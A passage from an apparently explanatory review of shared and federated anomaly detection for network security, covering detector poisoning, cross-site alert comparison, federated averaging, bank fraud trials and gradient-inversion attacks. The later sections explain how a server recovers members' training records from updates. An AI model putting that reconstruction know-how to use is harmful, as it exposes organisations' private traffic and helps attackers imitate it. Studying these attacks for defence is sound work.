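Both methods restored full detection, but the direct one increased false alarms by a factor of roughly two or more. (*Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010), a thesis by the lead researcher on the 2008 work, gives slightly lower false-positive rates, including 0.16% for the direct method on "lists".) The direct method raised more false alarms because it deleted far more of the model. On "www1", it removed about 65,000 of 1.16 million sequences, while the indirect method removed only 231, so most of what the direct method deleted was probably harmless. Half an hour of computing is worth spending to avoid that, unless an attack is under way and the site needs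 a corrected model immediately.

The 100% figure depends on favourable conditions, because in each case a member had already identified the same attack and added it to its abnormal model. Cretu and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to poison every member at once, which is plausible for a large group but less so for three hosts. They also assume that members are honest. A dishonest member could fill its abnormal model with common harmless sequences, and members using the direct method would then delete those sequences from their normal models and get more false alarms.

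### What the polymorphic test showed

Cretu and colleagues also ran a test with polymorphic shellcode, but only on the local cleaning. They generated 2,100 variants with CLET, one of the engines that Song and colleagues had measured. They put 20 variants into the training data of each of the 100 micro-models and the remaining 100 variants into the traffic used for the cleaned model.

Every micro-model flagged all 100 variants because it classified, on average, 82% of a variant's byte sequences as abnormal. The vote removed the variants, and the cleaned model then performed exactly as it had without any shellcode in its training data. The hosts never exchanged models in this test, so the result does not show that exchange helps against polymorphic attacks.

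Changing form worked against the attacker in this test, because an attack poisons a normal model by becoming familiar, and 20 variants did little to make the next one familiar. But the same variety is a problem for exchanging models. Cretu and colleagues call polymorphic attacks a "special challenge" because each attempt looks different and may end up in a different abnormal model. One member's model may therefore be little help in detecting the variant that reaches another. Ciocarlie repeats the test and the warning, but neither work tests the exchange on variants.

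With the threshold they used for the indirect method, a packet matches an abnormal model if at least 40% of its sequences are already in the model. Only about 18% of a new variant's sequences were in a micro-model trained on 20 others. As a rough guess, an abnormal model built from 20 variants would therefore probably miss the next one, although a model built from thousands might do better.

A member may not need help from other members to detect attacks like these, because its own model of normal traffic already flags them as anomalous. Exchange would matter more for a polymorphic attack that also imitates a site's normal traffic, since the local vote might then classify it as normal. Neither work tested that combination.

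### Comparing alerts across web servers

*Cross-domain Collaborative Anomaly Detection*, by Boggs, Hiremagalore and colleagues (2011), puts more emphasis on exchanging alerts. The researchers recorded eleven weeks of real traffic at university web servers. For eight weeks they used one server at Columbia and one at George Mason University, and for the other three they added a second at George Mason.

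The system looks only at the part of a web address that carries the user's input, such as a search term. It decodes disguised characters, converts letters to lower case and removes digits. Anagram then flags unusual requests at each site. The site sends these to the others as Bloom filters, the compact lists described earlier, which hide most of the content. The system treats a request as an attack if another site has flagged one of similar length that contains at least 80% of its five-character sequences.

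Comparison between sites filters out many false alarms because an odd but harmless request at one site is unlikely to appear at another, whereas attackers often try the same attack on many sites. The Columbia server's detector produced about 83 new kinds of alert a day on its own, and about four a day remained after the comparison.

Some harmless requests recurred across sites. One Microsoft Office plug-in sent the same unusual request to every server, and rarely used blog software produced others. The researchers therefore ran the system for a week, then told it to ignore anything it had flagged in that time. In the eight-week data, this cut the total number of false alarms from 46,653 to 362. It also meant the system ignored any attack from the first week that came back later.

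The table counts distinct attacks and distinct false alarms after that week.

| Data and rule | Distinct attacks | Distinct false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, two servers | 263 | 13 |
| Eight weeks, two servers, with a 60% match instead of 80% | 362 | 23 |
| Three weeks, three servers, any two must agree | 89 | 5 |
| Three weeks, three servers, all three must agree | 8 | 0 |

False alarms made up 0.03% of the requests the system examined. In the eight-week data, about 95% of all alerts were real, a far higher share than in the earlier base-rate examples. Agreement between sites explains part of this, but attacks were also not especially rare, because public web servers receive the same ones repeatedly.

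Boggs and colleagues could not measure the detection rate because they checked the alerts by hand, which reveals false alarms but not missed attacks. By design, the system also misses any attack aimed at a single site. Requiring all three servers to agree removed every false alarm but also about nine in ten of the attacks.

The third server helped find nine attacks beyond the 80 that the other two found without it. But it also introduced three new kinds of false alarm, which accounted for 1,006 of the 1,031 false alarms in that period.

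Recipients often had time to act on a shared alert. In the eight-week data, an attack took ten and a half days on average to appear at the second server, though the shortest gap was under two minutes. Katti and colleagues had found much shorter gaps, but they tracked attackers' addresses rather than the content of their requests.

### Do web formats limit polymorphism?

Boggs and colleagues argue that polymorphism is less of a problem for web requests than for shellcode. A request must follow the web protocol and contain input that the vulnerable application will accept. Attacks on the same flaw should therefore look similar at every site.

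Some of their examples support this. One attack on a forum system had to name a specific component and step of the password-reset page, and it would fail if the attacker changed those names. Decoding characters and ignoring letter case also counters some of the easiest ways to disguise an attack.

Other requests leave the attacker much more freedom. In one attack that the system caught, the request told an application to load a file from an outside web address. Of the request's 63 characters, 31 are fixed and the attacker can choose the rest. If the attacker used an unrelated address of the same length each time, only about 27 of the 59 five-character sequences (46%) would stay the same, too few to match at either the 80% or the 60% setting.

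The table above also suggests that the format allows for some variation. When the researchers lowered the required match to 60%, they found 99 more distinct attacks, an increase of 37.6%, though some of these may have been similar attacks on different applications rather than variants of one attack. Distinct false alarms also rose, by 76.9%.

The system also ignores POST requests, which carry data in the request body rather than the web address. Anagram could not model them well because their content varied too much. They made up only 0.34% of the traffic in 2010, but they give an attacker the most room to vary an attack. Many current web applications send much of their data this way, so the gap is probably larger today.

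Boggs and colleagues saw no sign that attackers were trying to evade the system, and acknowledge they cannot be sure it caught every widespread attack. Their results show that unmodified attacks often look alike at different sites. The claim about polymorphism holds for attacks in which the flaw determines most of the request, but not for web attacks in general.

### Why abnormal models travel better than normal ones

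Boggs and colleagues also measured how much the sites' models overlapped. They stored each model as a Bloom filter and calculated the share of set bits that two models had in common. The table gives the averages for the eight-week data.

| Type of model | Same server at different times | Different servers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41–42% | 3% |
| Abnormal | 39–53% | 10% |

The two George Mason servers shared only 2.4% of their normal bits, less than either shared with Columbia's. The similarity between two models seems to depend more on what the servers do than on who runs them. A large organisation with varied servers could therefore get some of the benefits of exchange by sharing models among its own servers.

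Abnormal models overlapped about three times as much as normal ones, which supports Cretu and colleagues' choice. But 90% of the bits still differed, and some of the overlap probably came from harmless requests that were rare everywhere. Another member's abnormal model is useful for the attacks that both sites face, but much of the rest of the model is irrelevant.

The usual explanation is that attacks depend less on the victim than normal activity does. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the example of a machine infected with botnet malware, which regularly contacts its control server whatever else is happening on the network. They trained detectors with attack records from other networks and found that the detectors caught many more kinds of attack. They also warn that if two networks record traffic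 differently, a detector trained on data from both may learn to recognise where a record came from instead of whether it was an attack.

Normal models have the opposite problem. Maggi, Robertson and colleagues point out that web applications are usually built for one purpose, and that anomaly detectors raise false alarms whenever the application changes. If a model can stop fitting its own site after an update, it is unlikely to fit another organisation's site. Sharing a normal model is also riskier, because it helps attackers blend their attacks into normal traffic.

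*Model Aggregation for Distributed Content Anomaly Detection*, by Whalen, Boggs and Stolfo, covers an important exception, a single application whose requests are spread across many servers. Each server sees only some of the normal traffic, so its model flags many harmless requests that usually go to other servers. Exchanging abnormal models would make this worse, because they would be full of those harmless requests.

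They combined the normal models instead. With Bloom filters, this only requires setting each bit that is set in any server's model. In a simulation with 25 servers, the combined models performed about as well as a single model that had seen all the traffic. A combined model scored a random attack higher than a random harmless request about 97% of the time on one dataset and about 99% on the other. These figures are a poor guide to the number of false alarms on a busy site, because the test data contained as many attacks as harmless requests.

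Members can therefore usefully pool normal models if they run the same software for similar users, as branches of one company might. Hospitals with different websites and records systems would do better to exchange abnormal models or alerts.

### What members exchange instead of whole models

Some recent systems share less than a complete model. In *PROTEAN* (2025), members exchange prototypes, each roughly a typical example of one class of traffic in numerical form. This can help a member detect an attack that is rare in its own data but common elsewhere. The paper leaves the question of how well the system resists poisoning for later work.

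*Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) describes a method in which organisations share compressed versions of their accounting records. Each organisation uses its own compression method on both its records and a generated dataset that all of them hold. A central analyst compares the compressed copies of that dataset to work out how the different versions correspond, then trains one anomaly model on all the compressed records. Each organisation receives the model and uses it to pick out entries for auditors to check.

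Other systems use federated learning, in which members exchange updates while the model is still being trained. In *Entente* (2025), members train on their own network logs, and an outside party, such as their parent organisation, runs the server that combines the updates.

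## Training one common detector by federated learning

Federated learning gives every member one common detector. This is simpler to run than a collection of anomaly models from other members, since a site with such a collection has to run them all and decide which to trust. But an attack that gets past the common detector at one member will probably get past it at the others.

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and federated averaging, a method many systems still build on. The method was designed for phones, which each hold a little private data and have unreliable connections, so it picks a random fraction of them for each training round. A group of hospitals or banks has far fewer members with far more data each, and all of them can take part in every round.

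### One round of federated averaging

The common detector is usually a neural network, which turns the numbers describing an event into a score through many multiplications and additions. The multipliers are called weights, and training means adjusting them. A round works as follows:

1. A server sends the current weights, w, to every member.
2. Each member splits its own records into small batches. For each batch, it moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the detector's error: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w). Here ℓ is the error on the batch, ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step.
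3. Member k ends up with its own weights, w_k. It sends these to the server, or sends only the change from w, which carries the same information.
4. The server averages the results, counting each member in proportion to its number of records:

   w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k

Here n_k is the number of records at member k and n is the total. The next round starts from the new w.

Suppose three members have 600, 300 and 100 records, and that after local training one weight is 0.2 at the first member, 0.4 at the second and 1.4 at the third. The new common value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.38. If the weight was 0.5 when the round began, the members' updates were −0.3, −0.1 and +0.9. Adding their weighted average, −0.12, to 0.5 also gives 0.38. The server repeats this for every weight. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues used to read handwritten digits had 199,210 weights.

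A member usually takes many steps in each round, such as 60 for five passes through 600 records in batches of 50. If every member took just one step using all its records, averaging their models would give exactly the same result as training a single model for one step on the pooled data. Taking more steps between averages cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in experiments by McMahan and colleagues, but it also lets the members' models drift apart, and they drift further when the members' data differ.

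All members have to start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-reading networks on separate samples of 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they began from different random weights, but made smaller errors than either network when they began from the same ones. One likely reason is that two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated units. Members therefore can't just average neural networks they have already trained separately, as Whalen and colleagues could with their Bloom filters.

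### Putting everyone's records in the same form

Averaging a weight across members makes sense only if the weight multiplies the same quantity at each one. Members of a federated system therefore need the same fields in the same order before training begins, whereas Chase and First Union could use bridging models to work around their mismatched fields.

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *A Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Scheme based on Federated Learning*, used a 43-field version of NetFlow, a common format for summarising network connections. They removed the addresses and port numbers, leaving 39 fields, so that the detector could not simply memorise which machines had acted as attackers in the test data.

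The fields also need a common scale. A usual method is to convert each value x to a number between 0 and 1:

scaled value = (x − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

Suppose a hospital and a small clinic each scale transfer sizes from 0 to 1, using their own smallest and largest transfers. The smallest is close to zero at both, but the largest is 10 GB at the hospital and 100 MB at the clinic. A 100 MB transfer then becomes 0.01 at the hospital and 1 at the clinic, and the common detector treats them as quite different events. Upadhyay, Tickoo and colleagues ran into this problem in a trial with two banks, described in *Project AIKYA*, and created separate datasets just to set a standard scale.

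Text is harder to standardise. In *CELEST*, Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022) built a detector for malicious web traffic, which has to handle web addresses full of words that were not in its training data. They trained a shared model that turns fragments of text into lists of numbers, giving similar fragments similar lists. Each member in turn updated this model on its own web addresses and returned it to the server. With the other fields added, each web request was represented by 5,862 numbers.

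### Training without labels

The method so far needs labelled records, which network defenders rarely have. An autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. When trained on normal activity, it rebuilds normal records well and unusual ones badly. *Federated Attention Autoencoders with a Stochastic Aggregation Scheme for Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes this difference in error as the basis for detection. Members can train an autoencoder by federated averaging, like any other neural network. *Federated Intrusion Detection System Based on Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier system, by Md Tayeen and colleagues, that did so on normal network traffic.

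*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) gives a worked design for water plants. The autoencoder compresses ten consecutive sets of sensor readings to 24 numbers and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeds 99.5% of the errors on clean data. Each "plant" in the test was a separate stretch of time from public test datasets. Training took 25 rounds and 17 seconds on ordinary hardware, so computing power is hardly an obstacle. But a threshold set this way flags about 0.5% of harmless activity. At one million checks a day, that is 5,000 false alarms, five times as many as in the first row of the base-rate table.

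Members share one detector, but each can set its own threshold. *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks* (2026) tested this on real hardware, with three routers as the members. At one strictness setting, the threshold was 0.0516 at the first router and 0.0286 at the third. An event with an error of 0.04 would set off an alarm at the third router but not at the first.

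A local threshold corrects for a site whose traffic is generally harder to reconstruct. It does not help detect an attack that the common detector reconstructs well, which can happen if the attack resembles another member's routine traffic.

### Why uneven data cause trouble

An IT support firm might use remote-control software all day, while at a hospital the same software might appear only when an intruder installs it. If both organisations help train a shared autoencoder, it learns to reconstruct the software's traffic, and an intruder's use of it at the hospital no longer stands out.

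Labels don't solve the problem. Suppose the firm has 600 such connections, all marked harmless, the hospital has 100, all marked as attacks, and the two sets are identical in the recorded fields. The best a single detector can do is give every connection the same score, about a one-in-seven chance of being an attack. Whatever threshold the members agree on, either the hospital misses the intruder or the firm gets hundreds of false alarms. This is another case of the "benign trigger", in which averaging has removed the local knowledge needed to tell the two sets apart.

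Averaging can also make the common detector miss a rare attack that one member's model has learned to recognise. In the earlier example, the three members have 600, 300 and 100 records. Suppose the detector recognises a certain attack only if one weight, which starts at 0.2, reaches 1.0. Only the smallest member has seen the attack, and its training raises the weight to 1.4. If the other two leave it at 0.2, averaging in proportion to record counts gives 0.32, and the common detector misses the attack.

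What happens next depends on the other members' data. If their records have no bearing on that weight, they leave it wherever the last round put it. The small member then closes a tenth of the remaining gap each time, and the weight passes 1.0 in the eleventh round. But if some of their harmless traffic looks like the attack, their training may pull the weight back to 0.2 in every round. It then stays at 0.32 however long they continue. (A real detector spreads what it knows over many weights, so this is only a sketch.)

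In the tests in *PROTEAN*, some members' accuracy on their rarest attacks was close to zero under plain averaging. Overall accuracy hides such failures because common kinds of traffic dominate it. Weighting every member equally would raise the average in the example from 0.32 to 0.6, but it would also give a small malicious member more power to corrupt the detector.

### Adjusting the method to uneven data

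With local fine-tuning, each member takes the finished detector and trains it a little longer on its own records. The hospital can train its copy to treat remote control as suspicious there. But a member's own records contain no examples of most of the attacks it joined the group to learn about, so too much fine-tuning can erase the detector's ability to recognise them. Some methods therefore average only part of the network and keep the rest private. Others train a local model alongside the common one and penalise the distance between them.

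Members with similar data can also form groups and train one detector per group. The small groups Katti and colleagues found, whose members faced the same attackers, would be natural candidates. But each detector then has less data to learn from, and it learns nothing from attacks seen only in other groups.

*PROTEAN* keeps one detector but has members exchange prototypes as well as updates. The first layers of the detector turn each record x into a list of numbers, φ(x). For each kind of traffic, a member averages these lists over its N examples to get a prototype:

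C = (1/N) Σ φ(x)

The server averages the members' prototypes for each kind and sends the results back with the new weights. In the next round, each member trains to minimise:

classification error + λ × (distance from the common prototypes)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the common weights)²

The λ term pushes members to describe the same attack in the same way. The μ term, which comes from an earlier method called FedProx, limits drift. After training, the detector gives each new record the label of the nearest common prototype.

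The researchers tested this on two public datasets, one from industrial devices and one from a 5G test network. They split each dataset among ten members and varied how unevenly they spread the attacks. In the most uneven version of the industrial data, eight of the ten members lacked one to five kinds of traffic. The table gives the results for the most uneven version of each dataset, weighting every kind of traffic equally.

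| Method | Accuracy, industrial devices | Accuracy, 5G network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | 54% | 47% |
| Prototypes without averaging the weights | 57% | 45% |
| Averaging with the limit on drift (FedProx) | 87% | 72% |
| *PROTEAN* | 93% | 80% |

Limiting drift produced most of the improvement. Prototypes added another six points on the industrial data and eight on the 5G data, where results varied by about six points from run to run.

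By contrast, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, found that FedProx gave no gain over plain averaging on simulated payments. They attributed this to the similar structure of the members' records. Both experiments created the unevenness in their data artificially, so neither shows how much a real group of organisations should expect.

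### Attacks that only another member has seen

The main reason to join is to catch an attack that has so far hit someone else. Sarhan and colleagues made an early attempt to test this across different networks. Earlier studies had mostly split a single dataset, but Sarhan's team used two, each representing one organisation. One contained nine kinds of attack on a simulated network, and the other four kinds from a network of connected devices. Both came from laboratories at the same Australian research centre. The table shows the results for their simpler neural network.

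| How the detector was trained | First dataset: detection rate | First dataset: false-positive rate | Second dataset: detection rate | Second dataset: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 94.8% | 4.7% | 94.2% | 5.7% |
| Both datasets pooled | 99.4% | 0.7% | 94.0% | 6.3% |
| The other dataset only | 4.2% | 1.5% | 91.7% | 19.3% |

The last row, the paper's "localised" baseline, is weak because it shows how an organisation fares with a detector borrowed from a completely different network. An organisation deciding whether to join would want to compare the common detector with one trained on its own traffic, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. A false-positive rate of 4.7% would mean 47,000 false alarms for every million harmless events.

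The reported figures are also inconsistent. Sarhan and colleagues report that the common detector caught between 82% and 88% of each of the nine kinds of attack in the first dataset, so its overall detection rate can't be 94.8%. The study is better evidence that detectors trained on one network work poorly on another than of how well a common detector works.

*CELEST* used live networks and a fairer baseline. Ongun and colleagues had access to the web logs of two large universities, which recorded about 20 million and 9 million events a day. They set aside the most popular websites and mixed in recorded traffic from malware. Some came from Mirai and Gafgyt, which infect connected devices such as home routers, and some from a collection of programs that steal data. Each university had labelled examples of one type, and the test was whether it could detect the type that only the other had seen.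 (Ongun and colleagues published the work in an IEEE journal in September 2025.)

Each detector's score is the area under a curve that plots the share of its alarms that were real against its detection rate, at every possible threshold. A perfect detector scores 1. The last column gives the common detector's false-positive rate when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the malware.

| University | Seen locally | Seen only by the other | Own detector | Common detector | False-positive rate |
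|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mirai | Gafgyt | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.2% |
| First | Mirai | Data theft | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1% |
| First | Gafgyt | Data theft | 0.24 | 0.75 | 1% |
| Second | Data theft | Mirai | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Second | Data theft | Gafgyt | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.2% |

The common detector performed best in every comparison, and by a wide margin when the two types of malware were very different. After filtering, the logs held between 1,900 and 31,000 requests per half hour, so a false-positive rate of 1% would still produce 19 to 310 false alarms in that time.

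Ongun and colleagues recorded the Mirai and Gafgyt traffic in their own isolated test system, while the data-theft traffic came from another research group. The detectors may therefore have partly recognised where a record came from, as Apruzzese and colleagues warned. This might partly explain why each university's own detector did well on the other device malware but poorly on the rest.

Ongun and colleagues also tried larger groups by splitting the two universities' networks into as many as 30 members. Going from 4 members to 30 raised the score for data theft at the first university from 0.71 to 0.81, but the score for Gafgyt there was almost unchanged, at 0.90 and 0.89. Every added member also brought more malware samples, so any benefit could come from more members, more data or both.

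*PROTEAN* reports the largest gains of this kind. In the industrial data, one member had no examples of four kinds of traffic, and its own detector caught none of them. The common detector caught 77% of one kind and more than 99% of the other three. But all ten members' records came from the same dataset, so the attacks one member trained on were very similar to those another was tested on. Real attacks would vary more between victims.

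### Attacks that no member has labelled

A polymorphic attack may be new to every member. Ongun and colleagues simulated this harder case by adding all three types of malware to both universities' traffic without labels. The common detector had learned only from older alerts and scored between 0.06 and 0.22, so pooling the members' knowledge did not help it detect malware that was new to all of them.

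They then added a labelling step. In each round, the common detector and a separate anomaly model at each university picked out the most suspicious records, and analysts labelled them for use in the next round. The experiment used the true labels in place of real analysts. Scores rose to between 0.28 and 0.59 with ten records to label, and to between 0.69 and 0.87 with 500, not far below the 0.72 to 0.97 of a detector with full labels.

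The method's description implies that this budget applies to every round, and a round lasted half an hour. If an analyst spends five minutes on each record, 500 records would take about 42 hours. Even ten would take 50 minutes, so one analyst could not finish them before the next batch arrives. A real group would need longer rounds or a much better anomaly model to choose the records.

The same researchers also staged attacks on the two live networks in 2021, using a modified version of Mirai that could infect only their own virtual machines. The first university labelled the traffic and the second did not, so the second's own detector could not recognise it. The common detector trained for ten days in June. The table shows how well it detected the June attack and two later ones at the second university.

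| Days of training | June | August, similar attack | October, changing domain and address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In October, the control server moved to a new address and domain every 30 hours, so shared indicators would have gone out of date quickly. The common detector still recognised much of the traffic four months after its training. This is encouraging, but it tests resistance only to new infrastructure, because the malware was otherwise much the same. It apparently kept using an unusual port, 2323, which was among the detector's inputs. An attack that also changed its tools or methods would be a harder test.

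The first two rows suggest that the detector learns slowly. An indicator can reach other members within minutes, whereas the second university needed several days of attack labels from the first. So the two kinds of sharing could work together, with indicators covering the first days and the common detector covering later versions of the attack.

On one day in June, Ongun and colleagues checked the 100 most suspicious requests at each university. About 90% at the first and 86% at the second were attacks, counting every unconfirmed case as a false alarm. Many were attacks the researchers had staged, but without those, about 76% at each university were real, which is still very high compared with the base-rate examples. The real attacks included 42 malicious web addresses that the universities' commercial detection system had missed and VirusTotal confirmed.

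Encryption is an obstacle here too, because it hides the full web address from a network monitor. The domain and the rest of the web address were the most useful inputs to *CELEST* and scored 0.88 on their own. The outside server's address and port alone scored 0.63.

Monitoring activity on the victim's machine avoids that limit. In *Federated Cyber Defense*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on how ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, reads from and writes to a disk. They work for Sherpa.ai, which sells the federated learning platform they tested. The four members were laboratory computers running Windows 7, with disks of different types and sizes. The platform built the common model, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), in two rounds of communication.

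The common detector was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 90.5% to 93.0% for detectors trained on a single machine and 99.9% for one trained on pooled data. The company's headline gain of 9% is over the worst single-machine detector, and the gain over the best is 6%. The data was split at random, so the training and test data contained the same seven families of ransomware, and probably moments from the same runs, which makes the result weak evidence of how well the detector would catch new ransomware.

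### Linking traces of one campaign

Besides improving the detector, updates may show that several members face the same attacker. Their training should then push the common model in similar directions, which the server could detect. Röder, Babu and Schleif (2026), in *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators*, tried to strengthen this signal by building each member's threat indicators into its update.

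A member first computes its normal update. Then it finds the connections in its own traffic that match its indicators and runs a second round of training from the same starting weights. This teaches the model to describe the matching connections in similar numbers and to push all others away. The member adds the two results together and sends only the sum:

update = ordinary update + λ × indicator update

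The server calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The server then groups members whose updates are similar enough. Members don't send any indicators, but whoever runs the server can see which organisations share an attacker, which is itself sensitive.

The researchers created ten members from a public dataset of 13 botnet campaigns, each given parts of three to five campaigns. They measured how well the server's groups matched the true campaigns, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The new method and plain federated averaging, which uses no indicators, both scored 0.97 at their best rounds. Averaged over the first seven rounds, the new method scored 0.85 and plain averaging 0.80, a difference well within the variation between runs. A version that used only the labels "attack"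 and "harmless" scored 0.86. On a second dataset with more varied attacks, the new method and plain averaging both peaked at 0.58.

The server can therefore recognise campaigns from the same drift that makes a common detector worse, but the indicators made no measurable difference. Röder and colleagues accept this result and attribute it mainly to the uneven data.

The method depends on that drift, which limits its use. Scores fell from 0.97 to below 0.40 when members made ten passes through their data in each round instead of one. The settings that suited the grouping also produced a weak detector. The server must also read each member's update separately, so members cannot use encryption that would hide individual updates.

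### Trials by banks

Banks have gone further than most in testing federated learning between companies. Project Aikya began as an experiment by Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and the bank BNY. Upadhyay and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept among trusted participants that used computer-generated payments.

Each bank had one kind of anomaly to learn. The first bank's anomalies involved customers whose phones were far from where they should have been, and the second's involved very large payments from accounts only hours or days old. The common model detected both kinds and performed at least as well as each bank's own model. But between 25% and 35% of the payments were anomalous, so the trial provides very little evidence about false alarms in normal business.

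A larger trial followed, with the Royal Bank of Canada, the security company DeepTempo and the chip maker NVIDIA. The paper by Roth and colleagues shows that this trial also used synthetic data, although J.P. Morgan's announcement says that each institution trained a model "on its own data". The researchers generated 200,000 payments for each of five simulated banks, with a more realistic fraud rate of 0.5% to 0.6%, and gave the banks different mixes of fraud.

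They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real (P) and the detection rate (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

| Training | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Each bank alone | 0.643 |
| Federated averaging | 0.903 |
| All data pooled | 0.925 |

The common detector got most of the benefit of pooling and converged within three to five rounds. It scored above 0.94 even on kinds of fraud missing from a bank's own training data. But the trial's design made banks almost certain to do badly alone, because each trained on only some of the frauds in the test. The frauds also followed fixed rules, so a detector that learned a rule from one bank could apply it directly at another. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that real criminals adapt, real banks differ far more in size, and the trial assumed every member was honest. They recommend running the system alongside existing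 controls on real payments, without letting it block any, before any bank relies on it.

Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages, ran similar experiments in 2025 with ANZ, BNY, Intesa Sanpaolo and Google Cloud. FinTech Global's *Swift AI tests double fraud detection success* reports that they doubled success in detecting fraud. An ANZ executive quoted in KBI.Media's *Swift AI Innovation Creates Blueprint for Banks to Stop Fraud Faster* said the work proved that federated learning could improve detection. Banks did not rely on these experiments as a service either. Of the trials described here, the two universities' trial came closest to normal operation, because their common detector ran on live traffic and blocked connections to the staged control server as they happened.

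## What shared models reveal, and how to limit it

Members in these trials sent updates but not their records. Descriptions of such systems often promise more than keeping records local. *A Federated Learning Approach for Multi-stage Threat Analysis*, for example, presents a detector of long-running intrusions that organisations can train together "without exposing their raw log data". Each member keeps its logs but computes its update from them, so whoever receives the update can try to reconstruct the logs. Keeping data local does not by itself ensure privacy, as *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes in reviewing such attacks.

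### Three kinds of leak

Researchers usually divide the attacks into reconstruction, membership inference and property inference (e.g. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026, *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*). The table gives examples of what each could reveal about a hospital.

| Leak | Question it answers | What a rival could learn | What an attacker could learn |
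|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | What do the records contain? | Which suppliers and clinics the hospital connects to | What its normal traffic looks like, and so how to imitate it |
| Membership inference | Did the hospital train on this particular record? | Whether it exchanged data with a certain partner | Whether it has noticed the attacker's own traffic |
| Property inference | Is something true of its data as a whole? | Whether it has suffered a breach | Whether it runs a system with a known flaw |

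The server operator is best placed to try all three because it receives each member's update separately. Other members see only the common detector, though they can compare the versions they receive from round to round.

### Recovering records from an update

Many detectors begin with a fully connected layer. Each unit in it multiplies every input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result only if it is positive. When the member trains on a single record x, the gradient for a unit's weights is c × x and the gradient for its bias is c, where c is the same number in both. Anyone who sees both can divide:

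x = (gradient of the unit's weights) ÷ (gradient of its bias)

If a scaled traffic record is (0.16, 0.30, 1.00) and the bias gradient c is 0.05, the weight gradients are 0.008, 0.015 and 0.05. Dividing each weight gradient by c gives back the record exactly.

A batch of several records is harder to recover because each unit's gradient mixes all the records that activate it. Division works only for a unit that a single record activates, so Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi start with those units. They subtract each recovered record's contribution from the rest of the update. This leaves other units with only one record, and they repeat the process on those.

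In the original attack, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2019, the attacker makes up a record and a label, calculates the update they would cause, and adjusts them until that update matches the real one. This gave near-perfect results in shallow networks, but only for tiny batches, according to *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *GRNN* (2021) found that the attack began to fail on batches of more than eight images of handwritten digits and worked on colour photos only one at a time. Later attacks relaxed these limits. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) extended reconstruction to members that take several training steps before sending an update. *TabLeak* (2022) applied it to rows of a table, which are more like traffic records than photos are. From batches of 128 rows, the attack recovered 71.4% of the values overall and well above 90% of those with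 the highest confidence. It became less accurate as training went on.

The latest attacks recover whole batches of training data exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered all 64 rows of a table, with their labels, from one round of updates to an honestly trained network. When they altered the network first, they recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred on many datasets.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a server that tampers with the model. The server gives the first-layer units the same weights but different biases, so that each unit responds only to records that score above its own threshold. The difference between two neighbouring units then depends only on the records that fall between their thresholds. In the next round, the server narrows any gap that holds several records, and it uses an algebraic test to detect when a gap holds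 just one. In 11 rounds, it recovered all 2,048 of a member's income records and produced no false ones. Earlier attacks produced false records that the attacker could not tell from real ones.

Both results depend on conditions that members can partly control. The network must begin with a fully connected layer, and in the main experiments members took one training step per round, whereas in federated averaging they usually take many. The tampering server's attack also works only if members train whatever model it sends. An altered model would probably be a poor detector, so a member that tested it before training might notice the tampering.

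Other evidence suggests the danger is narrower than early demonstrations implied. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that a server that only observes is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, performance-optimised networks, even one image at a time. But that conclusion covers trial-and-error attacks on image networks. A detector that processes rows of traffic data can be much smaller and can begin with the kind of layer that exact attacks need.

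### Reconstruction of network traffic

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FedDef*, tested reconstruction on four public sets of network traffic. Their server followed the rules but knew the detector's design, the range of each field and the batch size. The server recovered every label and almost exact records when the detector was untrained and the records were handled one at a time. In one example, it got the duration, protocol and service right and was slightly off on the number of bytes sent. Once the detector was trained, the trial-and-error attack got only 52% to 71% of labels right, but division still recovered the records.

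Chen and colleagues then used 100 recovered harmless records to train a program that generates similar ones. In most tests, the generated records passed Kitsune, an anomaly detector not used in the training. This is the blending problem again, except that the attacker gets the sample of normal traffic from the update instead of by watching the network. The generated records were lists of features, though, and building a working attack with those features is harder.

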